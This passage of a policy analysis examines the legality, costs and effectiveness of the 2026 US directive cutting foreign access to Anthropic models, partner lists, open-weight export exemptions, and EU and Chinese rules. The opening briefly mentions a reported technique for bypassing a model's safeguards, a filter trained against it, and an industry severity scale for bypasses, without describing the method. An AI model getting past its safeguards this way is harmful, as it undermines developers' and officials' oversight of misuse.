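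In response, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. Their draft scores four things: how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily people can find the technique. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score very low on added ability. With an agreed scale, officials could have told Anthropic on 11 June how serious they thought the problem was, and the company could have answered with evidence.

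### Why lawyers doubted that access is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers that Lutnick relied on. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, from a separate rule, lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

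The department uses private letters of this kind fairly often, for example to stop a chip company from supplying a particular Chinese buyer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore finds nothing new in the method, but calls the breadth of this restriction unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world, not just suspect buyers.

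A more basic problem, according to Mayer Brown, is that someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill's supporters presumably thought the department did not already have that power.

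The department could reply that a hosted model transfers technology when it explains how to build an attack tool. That argument would be easier to defend, but it would justify controls on particular answers, not on the whole model, which also has harmless uses such as writing school websites. Officials would also have to say which controlled item the answers help people build, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify one.

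Four members of Congress, two from each party, also questioned the procedure in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether officials had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before the government lists an emerging technology, and whether officials had tested other models, including open ones, against the same standard.

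One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew it 18 days after issuing it, which gave the courts little time to decide whether he had the power to issue it. The government could therefore still threaten developers with a similar directive, even though its legality was unsettled. Because a lawsuit takes far longer than 90 minutes, a developer that received the same letter would probably obey first, as Anthropic did.

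The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips is easier to defend legally in this respect. It requires a licence for the physical chips that go to a data centre, so officials do not have to claim that an answer shown on a screen is an export.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

The executive order does not define "trusted partners", and who counted as one changed within weeks. Officials had approved many overseas organisations for Mythos before the crackdown, but the list of 26 June included only American ones. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when the controls ended.

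It was also unclear whether the government had to approve the first users of GPT-5.6 or was only told who they were. Semafor calls them "government-approved", but in the statement that Mayer Brown quotes, the developer said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

Officials have good reason to care about the length of these lists, because a longer list carries more risk of a leak. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance each year of letting an outsider use its account (the 1% is an invented figure). With the 12 partners that Glasswing started with, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 11% (1 − 0.99^12). With 161 organisations, roughly the number on Anthropic's expanded list, it is about 80%. A provider can close an account once it discovers a leak, but that doesn't remove the added risk. However, a shorter list protects fewer hospitals,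 banks and power companies.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the rules a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the administration had still not published its framework by the autumn. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Officials call the framework voluntary, but after what Commerce did to Anthropic in June, developers have reason to doubt that they can freely decline to take part. This pressure may well improve testing, but it leaves small developers and foreign defenders with no published rule to follow and no obvious way to appeal.

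### What 18 days without the models cost

The directive did very little to stop the most dangerous foreign actors. A state with its own models did not need Fable 5, and a criminal could switch to another hosted model or download an open one. The directive may have delayed someone who had found a more serious bypass and had no good substitute, but there is no public evidence that such a person existed.

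Everyone else also lost access to the models, which Anthropic said had been available to hundreds of millions of people. The security teams among them lost a tool for finding flaws, though they could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors.

Some of the harm lasted longer than the shutdown. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), a Stanford fellow and a former US intelligence official argue that foreign customers learned they could lose access to American AI overnight. Some European lawmakers called this power to cut off access a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. On 13 June, the day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers could run it anywhere.

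Graylin and Rosenwasser call such releases a response to the crackdown, but it can only have influenced the marketing, because training a leading model takes much longer than a day. They also report growth in the use of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. These models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before June, and low prices are enough to explain a lot of it.

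A lasting loss of trust could undermine the controls, because foreign customers might move from hosted American models to downloaded Chinese ones, where no provider can supervise what they do.

Graylin and Rosenwasser add that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. The directive affected a smaller share, because many immigrants have become citizens. But it barred a developer's foreign engineers, including those who might have repaired the model's safeguards, from using the model they had built. The letter of 26 June restored their access.

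### Why export law exempts published weights

While Fable 5 was unavailable, anyone could still download Kimi K2.7, which according to Anthropic could produce the same demonstration. American and European export rules and the Wassenaar Arrangement generally do not apply to software and information that the owner has published.

The exception makes practical sense. Officials decide whether to grant an export licence partly by considering who will receive the item, and a published file has no particular recipient. Once the file is public, a licence requirement would restrict honest exporters without stopping an enemy from downloading it. According to an article in Just Security, export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective" for this reason. Girnus points to the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict strong encryption software and largely failed.

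Exempting published model weights from export controls can reward developers for the riskier choice of publishing them. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences for some closed model weights but excluded published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. A developer whose closed weights were covered would have needed a licence to send them to one company abroad, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

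In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. The administration did not enforce the rule, so it provides no evidence on whether licensing closed weights works. Thirteen months later the same administration imposed a much broader restriction on Anthropic without a public rule. Under the diffusion rule, companies at least knew in advance what was covered. But even if officials had enforced it, it would not have affected criminals who use hosted accounts or open models.

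Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place everyone has to pass through, and there are few good candidates for open weights.

Governments can restrict a model most effectively before it is published, when only one company holds the weights. After publication, officials could order download sites to remove it. That would stop casual users and law-abiding companies, but people who already had copies could share them elsewhere. Governments could also require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent the powerful chips needed to run the largest open models. A gang would then have to pass the check or buy its own hardware. These checks would become less effective every year,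 because smaller models keep catching up with older large ones.

Tech Policy Press reports that some American officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. A ban would mainly stop law-abiding American companies from using the models, since criminals would ignore it.

### Whether a licence to publish would violate free speech

Any American law that required permission before publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that even the June directive, which concerned hosted models, raised a free-speech question, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

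It is harder to classify model weights as speech than code. A programmer can read another programmer's code and learn how it works, but nobody can read billions of numbers and understand what the developer meant. On the other hand, researchers publish weights to share their results, and a model's answers are mostly language. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

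American courts have already defined such protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, prove that a film was unprotected, and allow prompt court review. Later cases also require clear standards, so that officials cannot reward friends and punish critics.

The June directive would fail most of these criteria. Lutnick acted quickly, but he published no standard, showed Anthropic little evidence and could change his mind at any time. A better law could set a threshold based on tests, give officials a short deadline and let a developer appeal to a judge. The government's secret test of hacking ability would make appeals harder, because a developer cannot easily challenge a result without knowing how officials reached it.

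These protections would slow the government down, which is a problem if a model is dangerous. The delay matters least before publication, when the weights are still private and a few weeks of argument only set back the developer's schedule. Courts could also treat a refusal to allow publication of dangerous weights more leniently than a ban on a film, since the government would be trying to prevent a physical attack rather than the spread of an opinion.

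### The European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers but does not specify who may use a model. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must, among other things, assess risks, test the model against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market.

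Article 53 of the Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, such as giving technical documentation to regulators. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a leading open model has the same main duties as the developer of a closed one. This avoids the flaw in the diffusion rule, because a developer cannot escape those duties by publishing the model.

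But some of the duties are much harder to carry out for an open model. Its developer may never learn of an incident that it should report. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model from the market, but it cannot remove copies from private computers. The Act can therefore prevent harm from open weights mainly by making developers test them before release. A developer outside Europe that ignores the Act can still publish its weights.

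China has required security reviews for longer. Companies must pass an assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer an AI service to the public, and more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite this as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The industry has grown, but officials also use the reviews to enforce censorship, so the number of approved models does not show that the reviews make anyone safer.

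China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website or app. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, restricted foreigners' use of models that stayed on the provider's servers. Until China adopts a final list, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

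The draft would do little to keep capable models from criminals if Beijing adopted it unchanged, because it exempts published technology and eases licensing for open-source exports. But officials can refuse even a simple licence, so they could later use the same system to stop a dangerous release.

### Comparing the controls

The table applies the four questions to each control. It also applies them to a licence to publish weights, which neither the United States nor the EU requires.

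| Control | Malicious actors it can stop | For how long | Who else it blocks | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive of June 2026 | Users with no good substitute for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | 18 days | All users, including American defenders | Yes, by letter, though lost trust may not return |
| US review and partner lists | People who cannot get an approved account | Up to 30 days of review, plus any staged release | Defenders left off the list, especially abroad | Yes |
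| AI Diffusion Rule, on weights | Foreign buyers of closed weights | Never enforced | Foreign companies that want their own copy | Yes; the government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it |
| Licence to publish weights | Groups that cannot train or steal a model | Until someone else publishes a similar one | Researchers and companies that need open weights | A refusal can; a publication cannot |
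| EU AI Act | None directly; developers must look for ways to misuse a model | While the law lasts | Europeans, if the Commission restricts a model | A market ban can; a publication cannot |
| China's draft export controls | Foreign groups that seek restricted technology privately | Not yet in force | Foreign partners of Chinese developers | Yes |

None of these controls would do much against a state that trains its own models. Against gangs and terrorists, partner lists offer the best balance for hosted models, because officials can add partners if a list proves too short, and providers can close accounts that leak. The government could remove much of the current harm to defenders by publishing its criteria and letting excluded organisations appeal.

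Requiring a licence to publish model weights would do more against small groups, because open release is the only route to access on which a mistake can't be undone. But the United States could achieve very little by requiring licences alone, without other countries. The best American open model trails the best Chinese ones by about three months, so if the United States refused a licence, it would usually be withholding capabilities that people could already download from China. The Chinese government's decision therefore matters most at present, and its draft rules would make open releases easier to license than other exports.
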